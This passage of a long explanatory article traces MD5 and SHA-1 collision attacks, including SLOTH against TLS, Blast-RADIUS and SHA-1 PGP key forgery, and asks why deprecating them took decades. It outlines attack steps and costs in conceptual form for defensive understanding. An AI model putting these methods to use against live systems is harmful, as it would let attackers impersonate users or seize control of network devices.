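1. The attacker reads m₁ and computes colliding data C₁ and C₂. The hash state after m₁, the beginning of m₂′ and C₁ is now the same as the state after the beginning of m₁′ and C₂.
2. The attacker sends m₁′, which ends with C₂, to the server and receives m₂.
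3. The attacker copies m₂ into a space left after C₁ in m₂′, and sends the result to the client.

Both transcripts continue with the same m₂ after the collision, so their digests stay equal even though the attacker could not predict the server's nonce. The client's nonce comes before the colliding blocks, so the attacker has to compute a new collision for each connection while the client waits.

The attack also needs somewhere to put the random-looking data, and TLS has several suitable fields. A server skips extensions it does not recognise in the client's first message, and a client skips unfamiliar names in the list of CAs that a server sends when it asks for the client's certificate. Each of these fields can hold about 64 KB.

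### The SLOTH attacks

Bhargavan and Leurent called their attacks SLOTH, for "security losses from obsolete and truncated transcript hashes". In their main demonstration, a client that logs in with its own certificate connects to a malicious server, which uses the client's signature to log in to an honest server as the client.

The malicious server must also know the encryption key for its connection to the honest one. In the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on keys, the server supplies two numbers, g and p, and the client picks a secret x and sends the remainder of g^x on division by p. The malicious server picks a number k and supplies g = k and p = k² − k. Since k² and k differ by p, they leave the same remainder, and so does every higher power of k. The client therefore sends k whatever its secret is. The malicious server has chosen k so that it knows the secret that produces k from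 the honest server's numbers. Checking whether p was prime would have exposed the trick, but most TLS software did not do this.

A chosen-prefix collision for MD5 takes about 2^39 evaluations. A modified version of Marc Stevens's HashClash program found one in an hour on a machine with 48 processor cores. Few people would wait that long for a web page, but automated programs may. Standard Java clients kept the connection open indefinitely as long as the attacker sent regular warning messages.

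TLS 1.2 introduced this weakness in 2008, when MD5 was already known to be weak, by letting the two sides choose a single hash function and including MD5 among the choices. Earlier versions required MD5 and SHA-1 together, which would have raised the work needed for this attack to 2^77.

| Target | What the attacker gains | Hash | Cost of the attack | Cost of a second preimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
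| TLS 1.2, client login | Impersonates the client | MD5 | 2^39 | 2^128 |
| Draft of TLS 1.3 | Impersonates the server | MD5 | 2^39 | 2^128 |
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1, handshake | Forces weak encryption | MD5 and SHA-1 | 2^77 | 2^160 |
| IKEv2, which sets up VPN connections | Impersonates one side | SHA-1 | 2^77, in advance | 2^160 |
| SSH, for remote login | Forces weak encryption | SHA-1 | 2^77 | 2^160 |

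Impersonating an ordinary TLS 1.2 website was harder, because the site's signature covers no flexible-length field in which to hide a collision. An attacker could still collect 2^64 of the site's MD5 signatures and then search for a match with about 2^64 MD5 evaluations per connection. That was too much work for academics but perhaps not for a government. About 31% of the million most popular websites would sign with MD5 if a client requested it. Firefox was supposed to refuse such signatures, but a bug in its cryptographic library made it accept them.

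Software makers reacted quickly. Firefox 43, the GnuTLS library, the content network Akamai and the Linux company Red Hat disabled MD5 signatures, and Oracle and IBM prepared updates for Java. The designers of TLS 1.3 removed MD5 signatures from their draft. Connections with MD5 signatures were probably rare by then, so dropping them broke little. Not every product in the table was exposed. *The SLOTH attack and IKE/IPsec* (Wouters, 2016) reported that Red Hat's own IKE programs were not vulnerable.

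The attacks that depended on SHA-1 remained theoretical in 2016. But Bhargavan and Leurent had shown that, with rare exceptions, these protocols did need collision resistance, and that engineers were wrong to argue that second-preimage resistance was enough.

### Turning a rejection into an acceptance

Nobody applied that lesson to RADIUS for another eight years. RADIUS dates from 1991, when people reached the internet by dial-up modem. Network operators still use it to control who may log in to routers, company VPNs and Wi-Fi networks. A router, for example, sends the user's name and password to a central server, which replies with an acceptance or a rejection. On internal networks, these messages usually travel unencrypted over UDP, a simple protocol for sending data.

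The router and the server share a secret. To prove that a reply is genuine, the server includes a value called the Response Authenticator:

MD5(code | ID | length | request's random number | attributes | shared secret)

The code is 2 for an acceptance and 3 for a rejection. The attributes are optional fields with further information. An attacker cannot compute this value without the secret, and for three decades that seemed to be enough protection.

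The flaw is that the secret comes last. As with the certificates of 2008, two messages that collide still collide after the same ending, and it makes no difference that the attacker does not know the ending. Goldberg, Haller and colleagues, in *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful*, turned this into an attack, known as Blast-RADIUS. In February 2024 they reported it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, and to CERT, which then coordinated the disclosure among the affected vendors. The attacker must be able to intercept traffic between the router and the server:

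1. The attacker tries to log in to the router with any wrong password, and intercepts the request that the router sends.
2. The attacker works out how a rejection and an acceptance of this request would begin, and computes two pieces of colliding data, R and A, so that MD5(rejection | R) = MD5(acceptance | A).
3. The attacker adds R to the request and sends it on. The server rejects the password, copies R into its reply and computes the Response Authenticator with the secret.
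4. The attacker discards the rejection and sends the router an acceptance containing A, with the server's Response Authenticator. The router finds the value correct and lets the attacker in.

The server copies R because of an attribute called Proxy-State. The RADIUS working group added it in 1995 so that intermediate servers could attach notes to a request and read them in the reply without keeping their own records. Servers must return it unchanged. Modern software apparently uses it only to detect request loops, but the attacker could fill it with arbitrary data and be certain that the server would include that data in its reply.

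At worst, the attacker gains administrative control of a network device and control of the internet traffic that passes through it, according to Cloudflare's *RADIUS/UDP vulnerable to improved MD5 collision attack*.

### A collision before the timeout

A RADIUS request contains a fresh random number, so the attacker cannot compute the collision in advance. The attacker has to finish before the router or similar device stops waiting for a reply, typically after 30 to 60 seconds. When Goldberg and colleagues started, HashClash on one good PC with a graphics card had a 25% chance of finishing within 85 minutes. The collision data it produced was also 512 bytes long, too long for a Proxy-State attribute, which holds at most 253 bytes.

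Shortening an MD5 collision means the birthday search takes more computation, as the team that forged a CA certificate in 2008 had found. Goldberg and colleagues instead split a longer collision, with six near-collision blocks, across two attributes. Each attribute begins with two bytes that give its type and length, so the colliding blocks had to contain the right two bytes where the second attribute began. They also precomputed the parts of the differential paths that did not depend on the request, and ran the rest of the computation on 47 machines, one of which had four graphics processors.

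They could then sometimes find a collision in under five minutes. Of the successful runs, they expected 2% to finish within four minutes and 16% within five. They abandoned about 43% of their attempts because the early results looked unpromising. An attacker can keep trying, since each failed login produces another request.

Five minutes is still longer than the usual timeout, so the team tested with longer ones. They set the timeout to ten minutes on the standard FreeRADIUS client. A Cisco firewall accepted a forged reply within 300 seconds, the longest timeout it permits. A Linux login module had a limit of 60 seconds, which the team raised to 600 by changing the source code.

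The demonstration therefore fell short of an attack on default settings, but probably not by much. Most of the team's machines dated from 2014 to 2017, and renting more computing power than they had would have cost about $50 an hour. They estimated that specialised hardware would be 10 to 100 times faster. A tenfold speedup would cut five minutes to 30 seconds, so they advised against relying on shorter timeouts.

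A long random secret does not stop the attack either, because the attacker never needs to guess the secret. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, does not help if the server checks it through the same RADIUS exchange, as the team confirmed with the login service Okta.

Many Wi-Fi networks are safer because their users normally log in with a method called EAP, which also produces an encryption key. An attacker who forged an acceptance would not have that key. The team also studied an organisation with about 80,000 members. Its VPN login was vulnerable, but it kept its RADIUS traffic on a restricted part of its network, so an attacker would first have had to break in there.

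### Repairs that kept MD5

RADIUS lacks cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the system. Two devices have no way to agree on a different hash function, so a server that replaced MD5 with SHA-256 in the Response Authenticator could not communicate with any old router.

The quick repair uses the Message-Authenticator, an attribute available in the standard since 2000. It contains an HMAC of the whole packet, computed with MD5 and the shared secret, and no known collision attack can forge it. Nearly all RADIUS servers are based on five implementations, and before the disclosure none of the five required the attribute by default for ordinary logins.

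Sending RADIUS's Message-Authenticator attribute is not enough unless the recipient requires it. An attacker can delete it from a request, because nothing else shows that the request has changed. If the attribute comes after the collision in a reply, an attacker can hide it inside a Proxy-State attribute, where the router does not look for it. Servers therefore have to put Message-Authenticator first. Because its value is unpredictable, the attacker then doesn't know the prefix needed to compute a collision.

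By the time Goldberg and colleagues published, every implementation they knew of had added this protection, but a particular network may not use it. A draft standard from July 2026, *Deprecating Insecure Practices in RADIUS* (DeKok, 2026), recommends that the settings that make devices require the attribute be off by default, though vendors may turn them on. Some old equipment never sends the attribute, and its makers may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business. A server that refused this equipment's requests would lock people out. If there are no intermediate servers, however, updating the central server is enough to stop the attack.

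The longer-term solution is to send RADIUS packets inside TLS, an arrangement called RadSec. Experimental versions have existed for more than a decade, but administrators found plain UDP much easier to run than a system of certificates. In November 2026 the standard was with the editors who prepare IETF documents for publication. *RadSec* (Rieckers, Cullen and Winter, 2026) keeps all the MD5 calculations, which allows RADIUS software to keep its packet format. Everyone who uses TLS over TCP has the same shared secret, the word "radsec". Because that secret is public, all the security comes from TLS.

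DeKok's draft would formally discourage RADIUS over UDP everywhere and forbid it outside secure networks. The working group had aimed to finish the draft by January 2024 but was still revising it two and a half years later. DeKok expects RADIUS over UDP to remain widely used for many years.

Alan DeKok, who leads development of FreeRADIUS, the most widely used RADIUS server, was well aware of MD5's weakness, which members of the RADIUS mailing list had raised in 1996. Yet in a November 2023 version of the same document, three months before he learned of the attack, he called the absence of attacks on the Response Authenticator "a testament to the design of RADIUS". Goldberg and colleagues instead thought that when nobody has published an attack on a system that uses MD5, the most likely reason is that few cryptographers have looked. They had found surprisingly little academic work on RADIUS,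 and the technique they used had been public since 2007.

### Why HMAC withstands collisions

HMAC protects RADIUS even with MD5 because of where it puts the secret. It hashes the message twice:

HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ | H(K₁ | m))

K₁ and K₂ are blocks derived from the secret key K. The inner hash starts with K₁, so its state already depends on the secret when it reaches the message. All the practical collision attacks on MD5 build their blocks for states the attacker knows. An attacker without the key does not know the state and cannot check whether two messages collide. The Response Authenticator adds its secret after the attacker's text, when the states for two different messages may already be equal.

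A proof also shows that HMAC is secure if the compression function behaves like a random function to anyone who lacks the key, even if the hash function is not collision resistant. Replacing MD5 or SHA-1 is therefore much less urgent in HMAC than in signatures.

That holds only while the key is secret and the protocol uses HMAC only to detect forgeries. Bhargavan and Leurent found an exception in TLS. Some login systems tie each login to one connection, identified by the HMAC value at the end of its handshake, so that a stolen login is useless on any other connection. An attacker who takes part in two connections knows both keys and can search for a pair of transcripts that give both connections the same identifier.

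TLS had also shortened this value to 96 bits, so a birthday search takes only about 2^48 evaluations. The search took 20 days on four graphics processors, partly because of bad luck, and Bhargavan and Leurent estimated that it would cost about $140 on rented machines. Replacing the older functions with SHA-256 raises the cost only to about $200, because the value is still too short. The designers of one affected login system switched to a stronger identifier.

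Developers now rarely need to work out which case applies to them. *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* (Valsorda, October 2026) recommends HMAC with SHA-256 for authenticating messages and SHA-2 for hashing, and lists MD5 and SHA-1 among the functions to avoid.

### A chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1

SHAttered, the SHA-1 collision of 2017, required both files to begin with the same data. In January 2020, Leurent and Peyrin published the first SHA-1 collision between messages with different prefixes.

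Leurent and Peyrin's attack begins, like those on MD5, with a birthday search that brings the two hash states closer together. SHA-1 allows far less control over the remaining difference than MD5 does. They therefore used a large graph of differences, in which a link means that one more pair of blocks could turn one difference into another, and searched for a path to zero that needed little computation. Their collision used nine pairs of near-collision blocks. They also found better ways to reuse partial solutions, which reduced the computation needed for ordinary SHA-1 collisions too.

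| Attack | Best earlier cost | Cost in 2020 | Price on rented graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-prefix collision, SHA-1 | 2^64.7 | 2^61.2 | $11,000 |
| Chosen-prefix collision, SHA-1 | 2^67.1 | 2^63.4 | $45,000 |
| Either kind, for MD5 and SHA-1 together | – | 2^67.2 | $720,000 |

The costs in the table apply to one model of graphics card, so they do not exactly match the earlier figures for SHAttered. The actual computation ran for two months on 900 cards and cost $75,000, because rental prices were higher at the time and some of the work went into tuning the attack.

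The last row concerns systems that put an MD5 digest and a SHA-1 digest side by side, as TLS 1.0 and 1.1 did. The combined 288-bit digest provides little more security than SHA-1 alone. Antoine Joux explained why in 2004. An attacker makes 64 SHA-1 collisions one after another, each giving a choice between two versions of a block. Combining these choices gives 2^64 messages with the same SHA-1 digest. MD5 has a 128-bit digest, so by the birthday bound 2^64 messages are about enough for two of them to also share an MD5 digest. Nearly all the work is in making the 64 SHA-1 collisions, which takes 64 × 2^61.2 = 2^67.2.

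### Two PGP keys, one signature

Leurent and Peyrin used their collision against PGP, the email encryption system. Many PGP users rely on each other, rather than on a CA, to confirm who owns a key, an arrangement they call the web of trust. Someone who has checked Alice's identity signs a statement that binds her name to her key, and others who trust the signer then accept it.

The attacker makes two keys, one with the victim's name and the other with the attacker's own name and photograph. The attacker asks somebody to sign the second key and its photograph, then moves the signature to the first key. Anyone who trusts the signer will believe that the attacker's key belongs to the victim.

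The two keys have different lengths, 8,192 and 6,144 bits, so the same bytes can belong to a key in one signed statement and to the picture in the other. The PGP format also makes forgery easier than the certificates of 2008 did, because the data that a signer adds, such as the date, comes after the key and the picture. The attacker doesn't have to predict that data and can take months to compute the collision.

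Leurent and Peyrin concluded that SHA-1 signatures now offered "virtually no security in practice". Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, objected that this was true only against someone with two months and tens of thousands of dollars to spend. His qualification matters a great deal for some uses, but little for a PGP user with a valuable identity, because the forger can take as long as the attack needs.

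The time needed to compute a collision matters most in attacks on live connections, because the attacker has to finish while both computers wait. The SLOTH attacks on SHA-1 in TLS and SSH later needed about 12,000 times less work than in 2016, but at Leurent and Peyrin's figure of 107 years on one graphics card, finding a collision within a minute would still take about 56 million cards. IKEv2 was a partial exception, because an attacker could compute the collision in advance and use it for any number of connections. The attack also depended on software that accepted oversized fields and weak Diffie-Hellman numbers.

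The developers of GnuPG, the main free version of PGP, responded by making its current branch reject SHA-1 signatures on identities. The older branch, version 1.4, still used SHA-1 by default for these signatures when the paper appeared.

Leurent and Peyrin listed other places where SHA-1 remained in 2020. Many email programs accepted SHA-1 certificates when connecting to a server, and at least one trusted CA still sold them. TLS and SSH still allowed SHA-1 signatures in their handshakes. Some operators used SHA-1 in DNSSEC, which uses signatures to protect the records that link site names to network addresses. Leurent and Peyrin suspected that many lesser-known or private systems also used SHA-1, but had no good way to count them.

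### Git's unfinished move to SHA-256

Git, the version-control system in which most software projects keep their source code, has depended on SHA-1 since Linus Torvalds wrote it in 2005. Git identifies every file and every commit, a recorded set of changes, by a SHA-1 digest. A commit's digest covers the digests of its files and of the commit before it. One digest therefore identifies a project's whole history, and a developer who signs that digest vouches for all of it.

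A SHA-1 collision would let an attacker prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same Git identifier, persuade a project to accept the first, and later give somebody the second. Replacing a file that an honest developer had written would take a second preimage. Git already uses a form of Stevens's counter-cryptanalysis to check for known types of SHA-1 collision.

Git has been able to manage projects with SHA-256 since version 2.29 in 2020. *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more* (Corbet, 2025) explains why few people can use this feature. Even a small project may have hundreds or thousands of copies on different computers, and their owners will not all convert them on the same day. Changing the hash function changes every identifier in the project's history, so Git must translate between the two sets of identifiers for SHA-1 and SHA-256 copies to exchange work.

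One volunteer, brian m. carlson, has written almost all of that code. In *When should we release Git 3.0?*, carlson (2025) estimated in September 2025 that the job would take 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 were ready. Git's developers had talked of releasing version 3.0, with SHA-256 as the default, in about a year. To meet that schedule, carlson would have had to write up to 75 patches for each intermediate release, which was unrealistic without more help. Corbet reported that the developers had not decided whether to wait for the translation code. Some wanted to set a date anyway to pressure the companies that host projects.

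Those companies are the other obstacle. Michal (2025), a participant in the same discussion, could already use SHA-256 projects on the hosting software Gitea, but GitHub rejected them. Developers have little reason to choose SHA-256 if their host refuses it, and without many requests, hosts have little reason to add it.

A year later Git 3.0 still had no release date. DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon* reported in September 2026 that SHA-256 was not yet the default and that the timing depended mainly on how quickly GitHub and other hosts supported it. The new default will apply only to new projects and, as carlson pointed out, existing ones will keep their current hash function.

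## Why working attacks changed practice slowly

Certificates, RADIUS, Git and DNSSEC all relied on MD5 or SHA-1, and the same research undermined all of them. Their users abandoned these functions at very different speeds, and some still use them.

| System | First serious warning | First collision | First forgery of a real object | End of issuance | End of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 certificates | 1996 | August 2004 | November 2008 | January 2009 (one Microsoft service: June 2012) | December 2011 (Chrome) to February 2014 (Windows) |
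| SHA-1 certificates | February 2005 | February 2017 | None known | January 2016, with a few exceptions | January to May 2017 |
| RADIUS (MD5) | 1996 | August 2004 | 2024 | Not ended | Not ended |
| Git (SHA-1) | February 2005 | February 2017 | None known | Not ended, SHA-256 optional since 2020 | No date |
| DNSSEC (SHA-1) | February 2005 | February 2017 | None known | Some operators still signing in 2020 | Not by 2020 |

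In 1996 Dobbertin and RSA Laboratories told developers not to rely on MD5's collision resistance. A delay counted from the 1993 pseudo-collision would be three years longer than one counted from that warning. For Git, "issuance" means creating new commits, and for RADIUS it means sending replies that depend on MD5.

| System | Warning to end of issuance | Collision to end of issuance | End of issuance to end of acceptance |
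|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 certificates | About 12 years | 4 years 5 months | 3 to 5 years |
| SHA-1 certificates | 10 years 11 months | Issuance ended 14 months before the collision | 13 to 16 months |
| RADIUS | 30 years so far | 22 years so far | – |
| Git | Nearly 22 years so far | Nearly 10 years so far | – |
| DNSSEC | At least 15 years | At least 3 years | – |

Certificate authorities (CAs) took about as long to stop signing with SHA-1 as with MD5. Anyone with a PC could make MD5 collisions for almost three years before CAs stopped signing with MD5, but nobody had made a SHA-1 collision when they stopped signing with SHA-1. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a working collision did not by itself determine how quickly CAs stopped using a hash function.

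### Discounting theoretical results

Stevens wrote that people keep using broken functions because of cost, risk calculations, unconvincing scenarios for abuse, and "even laxness". The history of MD5 certificates has many examples of unconvincing scenarios. People always had a reason to regard the latest attack as impractical, and each reason was correct for a time.

| Reason to wait | From | Until |
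|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a collision for the full function | 1996 | August 2004 |
| Random-looking collisions do not fit into real certificates | August 2004 | March 2005 |
| Colliding certificates must name the same holder | March 2005 | October 2006 |
| Researchers have fooled only a CA of their own | October 2006 | November 2008 |
| The researchers have not published their method | December 2008 | March 2009 |

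None of these reasons held for much more than two years after the first collision. A certificate authority that needed longer than that to change its systems could not safely wait for the next reason to fail before starting.

Even people who wanted change made similar judgements. In 2005 Steven Bellovin and Eric Rescorla studied how internet protocols could move to new hash functions. In *Deploying a New Hash Algorithm*, they wrote that the need was "not immediate" but that the move could not wait indefinitely. They thought collisions were not enough to attack the message that ends a TLS handshake, because an attacker has too little control over its contents. In 2016 Bhargavan and Leurent found ways around that limit, but their attack on this part of TLS still took too much computation to carry out.

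Some of the scepticism was reasonable. In 2009 researchers claimed a SHA-1 attack that needed so little computation that a collision should have followed within a year, but none did. Other warnings went too far. On the day SHAttered was announced, the security researcher Kenn White wrote that well-funded attackers could now impersonate others on many older networks, in a post that TechTarget (2017) reproduced. But SHAttered was an identical-prefix collision, and impersonation generally requires a chosen-prefix one.

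This discounting explains much about MD5 certificates and RADIUS, whose developers took the absence of a published attack as a good sign. It does not explain the end of SHA-1 certificates, because in 2013 Microsoft set dates for phasing them out, when the attack on SHA-1 was still theoretical.

### The browser that moves first

A browser that rightly refuses a certificate can still lose users. Eric Mill explained in *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* that people who cannot open an important site blame the browser and switch to another. Certificate authorities had a similar problem, since any that refused to sell SHA-1 certificates would lose customers to one that still sold them.

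Mozilla delayed removing MD5 from Firefox to give CAs time to react. According to its *Dates for Phasing out MD5-based signatures and 1024-bit moduli*, the CAs concerned had confirmed that they no longer issued MD5 certificates, but Mozilla still planned to accept existing ones until 30 June 2011.

In *Stop accepting MD5 as a hash algorithm in signatures*, a thread on Mozilla's bug tracker, Smith used a December 2010 survey to count the certificates that would be affected. One CA certificate, Equifax Secure Global eBusiness CA-1, accounted for 8,378 of them. VeriSign, which owned both that certificate and RapidSSL, had known about the deadline for a year. Another Equifax certificate accounted for 12, one in VeriSign's own name for 7, and no other for more than 3.

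Firefox continued to accept MD5 after the deadline. In 2012 the developers switched off MD5 support in a test version, which showed "Invalid Signature" at affected sites. One tester predicted that users would complain to the site, and its owners would answer that it worked for everyone else, even people with Internet Explorer. Mozilla's release managers had the change removed until there was a clearer error message and a plan to warn companies. The change reached users in Firefox 16 in October 2012, more than 15 months late.

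Mozilla's developers also had little time to spend on the change. Wilson had requested a matching change to the cryptographic library that Firefox shares with other programs in *By default, stop accepting MD5 as a hash algorithm in certificate signatures*. In the discussion that followed, Kai Engert, who was making the change, considered letting users click past the error at individual sites but decided against it because "we have more important work to do". The developers also worried that some companies had hardware that depended on MD5, so they planned a hidden setting to turn MD5 back on.

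The dates in the last column of the second table fit well with the idea that browser makers were afraid to move first. Browsers dropped MD5 one at a time, between three and five years after CAs had stopped issuing certificates that used it. For SHA-1, Microsoft, Mozilla and Google all aimed for the start of 2017, so no browser had to be the only one that refused a site. They finished within 16 months of when CAs stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates.

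### Protocols that could not change

RADIUS and Git have a more basic problem, because their designers built in a single hash function. Bellovin and Rescorla found versions of this problem in all three protocols they examined: TLS, S/MIME (which signs and encrypts email), and IPsec (which many VPNs use). "None of them got it right," they wrote in their slides for a talk that August, *Deploying New Hash Functions* (Bellovin and Rescorla, 2005).

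"Deploying a New Hash Algorithm" describes three kinds of program during a change of hash function: old programs that know only the old function, new programs that know only the new one, and "switch-hitting" programs that know both. Switch-hitting programs must still be able to communicate with old ones, or nobody will install them. When two switch-hitting programs communicate, they should use the new function, and an attacker should not be able to force them back to the old one.

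Email makes this difficult because the sender often knows nothing about the recipient's software. The sender could sign a message twice, once with each function. But when Bellovin and Rescorla asked developers how their programs treated a message with one good signature and one they could not check, they got three different answers:

- some programs checked only the first signature
- some reported an error
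- some accepted the message, with a warning about the other signature

Signing twice is safe only if the recipient has a program of the last kind. Most senders would therefore do better to use the old function, which every recipient's program could handle.

TLS already let two computers negotiate a hash function, but only for the HMAC that protects each piece of traffic, a use that collisions did not threaten. The standard fixed the functions for signatures in the handshake. A browser had no way to tell a website which functions it could check in a certificate, so a site with two certificates could not determine which one to send. Cloudflare and Facebook later had to guess which functions a browser supported from the way it opened its connection.

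In one variant of IPsec, the message that proposes algorithms also begins the key exchange, so the two sides cannot agree on a hash function first. Bellovin and Rescorla also pointed out that nobody had thoroughly tested negotiation in the protocols that supported it, and that unused code is likely to contain bugs.

These protocols lacked cryptographic agility. In November 2015, ten years after Bellovin and Rescorla's analysis, the IETF adopted formal advice on the subject, *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015).

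Agility can also weaken a system. Bellovin and Rescorla reported a general feeling among TLS developers that a single negotiated hash function would be better than the fixed pair of MD5 and SHA-1. TLS 1.2 made that change in 2008 but still allowed MD5, and the work needed to impersonate a client fell from 2^77 to 2^39. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that agility in a protocol includes preventing the use of vulnerable algorithms as well as introducing new ones.

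Lack of agility cannot explain the delay in replacing MD5 certificates, because every browser could already check SHA-1 signatures and a CA could switch to SHA-1 without negotiating anything. It explains more of the delay in replacing SHA-1 certificates, but less as time went on. In 2006 many systems could not check SHA-256 signatures. By 2014 nearly all could, yet more than 98% of certificates still used SHA-1.

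Other kinds of cryptographic algorithms have also been slow to be replaced. Barker and colleagues describe the move from Triple DES, an encryption method that NIST adopted as a stopgap in 1999, to its successor, AES. NIST published the AES standard in 2001 and disallowed Triple DES in 2024, 23 years later. NIST now recommends moving away from SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030, almost 26 years after Wang's team announced its attack.

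### Old devices and misplaced costs

When Bellovin and Rescorla's paper appeared, *Hashes*, a post on Adam Shostack's blog, warned of thousands or even millions of client programs that nobody could update. Such clients mattered a great deal in the last years of SHA-1's use, when old phones and payment terminals could not use anything else. They still matter for RADIUS, because some old routers cannot send the attribute that would protect them. Barker and colleagues note that a device that cannot change its algorithm or key size has to be replaced, and that designing for such changes from the start usually costs less.

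Old devices were a weaker excuse for continuing to use MD5. VeriSign used it in a certificate service for mobile phones in Japan, but about a week after the public demonstration, IT World Canada reported that the company had just moved that service off MD5 too.

The people who have to pay for a change are also often not the ones at risk. A forged certificate could be used to impersonate any website, so a bank could not protect its customers by spending money on its own certificate, and a small shop that replaced its MD5 certificate mostly helped other people.

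Chrome's warnings changed this by making an old certificate embarrassing for the site that used it.

RADIUS was the slowest to change, even though a company that runs it on its own network would both pay for the new equipment and suffer any break-in. The delay therefore can't be explained by one party paying for the fix while another is harmed by the attack.

### Not knowing where an algorithm is

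Microsoft told other companies to stop signing with MD5 in January 2009 but did not notice until June 2012 that its own licensing service was still doing so. Large organisations accumulate such uses easily. Mill described companies that buy the longest-lasting certificates they can, install them wherever they need them and forget about them. The cryptographer Paul Kocher said that many programs also kept databases of MD5 values, for example to recognise approved applications. He thought these problems could be solved and called it "incompetent" to keep using a broken algorithm.

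Browser makers did not know either, and both Chrome in 2011 and Firefox in January 2016 cut off users whose private networks had security products that signed certificates with old functions. Microsoft (2013) was more careful with MD5. It first offered its update as a download in August 2013, six months before the change took effect, so administrators could look for problems. The update also did not affect companies' own certificates, although Microsoft's *md5 signature hash deprecation and your infrastructure* advised replacing them.

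Stevens observed that someone checking a signature cannot know whether every signer has really stopped using the broken hash function. The official dates in the first table therefore look better than they should.

### What made change faster

VeriSign made the fastest change in the record, in four hours. It could act that quickly because its automatic RapidSSL system had issued 97% of the MD5 certificates in the researchers' collection, so one company could stop most of the problem, and because it had already planned to finish replacing MD5 by the end of the following month.

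SHA-1 issuance was only slightly more widely spread. Ryan Sleevi told the Chromium lists in 2014 that about seven organisations had issued 92% of the SHA-1 certificates valid beyond the start of 2017. These few companies could have agreed to end most of the long-lived issuance, and they did agree once Microsoft had set a date for all of them. RADIUS software was also concentrated, in five main implementations, and their developers quickly added protection in 2024. But thousands of network operators then had to install the update and turn the protection on.

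Browser makers and Microsoft could also make a certificate worthless on a chosen day, a power that nobody has over RADIUS or Git. Sleevi thought MD5 had shown that only disabling an algorithm would make CAs and software makers abandon it. The IETF can tell people not to use RADIUS over an open network, but it cannot disconnect the routers of those who do. GitHub may have comparable influence over Git, but so far its refusal to host SHA-256 projects has discouraged them from leaving SHA-1.

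Publishing the price of a collision seems to have persuaded people to act when the price was already low, and to have given them an excuse to wait when it was expected to become low later. The Chromium Blog justified the 2014 warnings by calling collision attacks on SHA-1 "too affordable". The CAs used Jesse Walker's price forecast to argue that they had until 2018. That argument was harder to make after the October 2015 estimate, which put the price of a collision at about $100,000 already. Symantec withdrew its request for another year within days.

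Retiring MD5 and SHA-1 required a replacement, and NIST had published SHA-256 in 2001, before the serious attacks on either function. But having a replacement achieved little by itself. About 13 years later, almost all certificates still used SHA-1.

Replacing certificates often also made the change easier. Google's websites still had SHA-1 certificates in 2014, which readers of Mill's article called hypocritical. But Google replaced its certificates every three months, so it could move to SHA-256 at the next routine replacement. A company that had forgotten about its three-year certificate had to treat the same change as an emergency.

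### The case for taking the time

Many engineers thought the risk did not justify the disruption. Florian Weimer, replying to Bellovin and Rescorla's draft, argued that "hardly anybody attacks protocols" (Weimer (2005), in *draft paper*). Attackers looked for mistakes in the software people ran. Later events gave his view a lot of support. Flame is the only malicious use of an MD5 or SHA-1 collision in this history, while Heartbleed, an ordinary programming error, may have exposed the keys of half a million certificates.

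By contrast, the victims of the disruption could be counted. They included the people, 37 million by Cloudflare's estimate, whose browsers could not use SHA-2. Without a weak certificate, these people were often left with an unencrypted connection or none at all. In a comment on Mill's article, one administrator complained that he had to keep Internet Explorer 9 because newer browsers would not open the control pages of his old devices, which were on an internal network where he saw no threat.

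There was also a technical argument for patience: new forgeries become impossible once CAs stop signing with the weak function. In January 2009 a contributor to the network operators' list NANOG (2009) wrote that CAs had already stopped and that nothing else was necessary. Old certificates would then expire without anyone having to break a website. Even Sotirov and colleagues acknowledged that one could consider the remaining risk acceptable.

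Waiting also made the final step less disruptive. If browsers had refused SHA-1 in 2006, they would have cut off a large part of the web. When Firefox refused it in 2017, this affected well under 0.1% of traffic. CAs had stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates four years before anyone published a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, and nobody is known to have forged such a certificate. CWI quoted Stevens as saying that the 2017 collision proved much of the industry had been too slow. A defender of the timetable could reply that browsers had almost finished retiring SHA-1 for website certificates by then.

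### How well that case holds up

There may have been more attacks than the known ones. Flame's forged certificate became valid in February 2010, and nobody outside the operation found it for 27 months. Nobody had noticed a false signature, and researchers found the certificate because they were investigating the malware. Stevens could identify the collision from that one certificate only because the attackers had used message differences that his detection program checked for. If the attackers had used a forged certificate only to intercept a few people's web traffic, there might have been no malware to investigate.

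Undiscovered forgeries, if there were any, were most likely rare and aimed at particular targets. A criminal who used a forged certificate against thousands of people would have shown it to thousands of browsers, and somebody would probably have kept a copy. The delay probably did no direct harm to most people, but a government official or a dissident had more reason to worry.

Flame also counters the argument that it is enough to stop issuing MD5 certificates. Its makers used a Microsoft signer that still relied on MD5 because the company had overlooked it when ending MD5 elsewhere.

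SHA-1's four-year margin was due in large part to luck. Between 2017, when browsers finished dropping support for SHA-1 certificates, and January 2020, the estimated computation needed for a chosen-prefix collision fell by a factor of about 12,000. No one, including the CAs that wanted to wait until 2020 or later, could have known when that improvement would come.

The best argument for patience is that change can break existing systems, but this applies much more to rejecting old signatures than to making new ones with a different hash. Moving from MD5 to SHA-1 in 2005 would have cut off almost nobody, and VeriSign's switch took four hours, so the work was probably modest. It is hard to find a good reason for RapidSSL's four-year wait. An early ban on SHA-1, however, would have excluded many people. Some of the delay after 2005 was useful, because Windows XP gained support for SHA-256 in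 2008 and people gradually replaced their old phones.

Most websites and CAs, however, had barely started to switch hash functions nine years after the first attack. Popular sites then made most of the change in 15 months. An earlier deadline to stop issuing weak signatures, with a later one to stop accepting them, could have reduced their number and kept old devices working for a while.

RADIUS was still vulnerable to an MD5 attack in 2024 because no one had set a deadline for a fix that would take years to deploy. The attribute that stops the attack had been in the standard since 2000. If vendors had required it in new equipment after the first MD5 collisions in 2004, the old equipment would have had 20 years to wear out.

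## The December 2026 warning that came without a published attack

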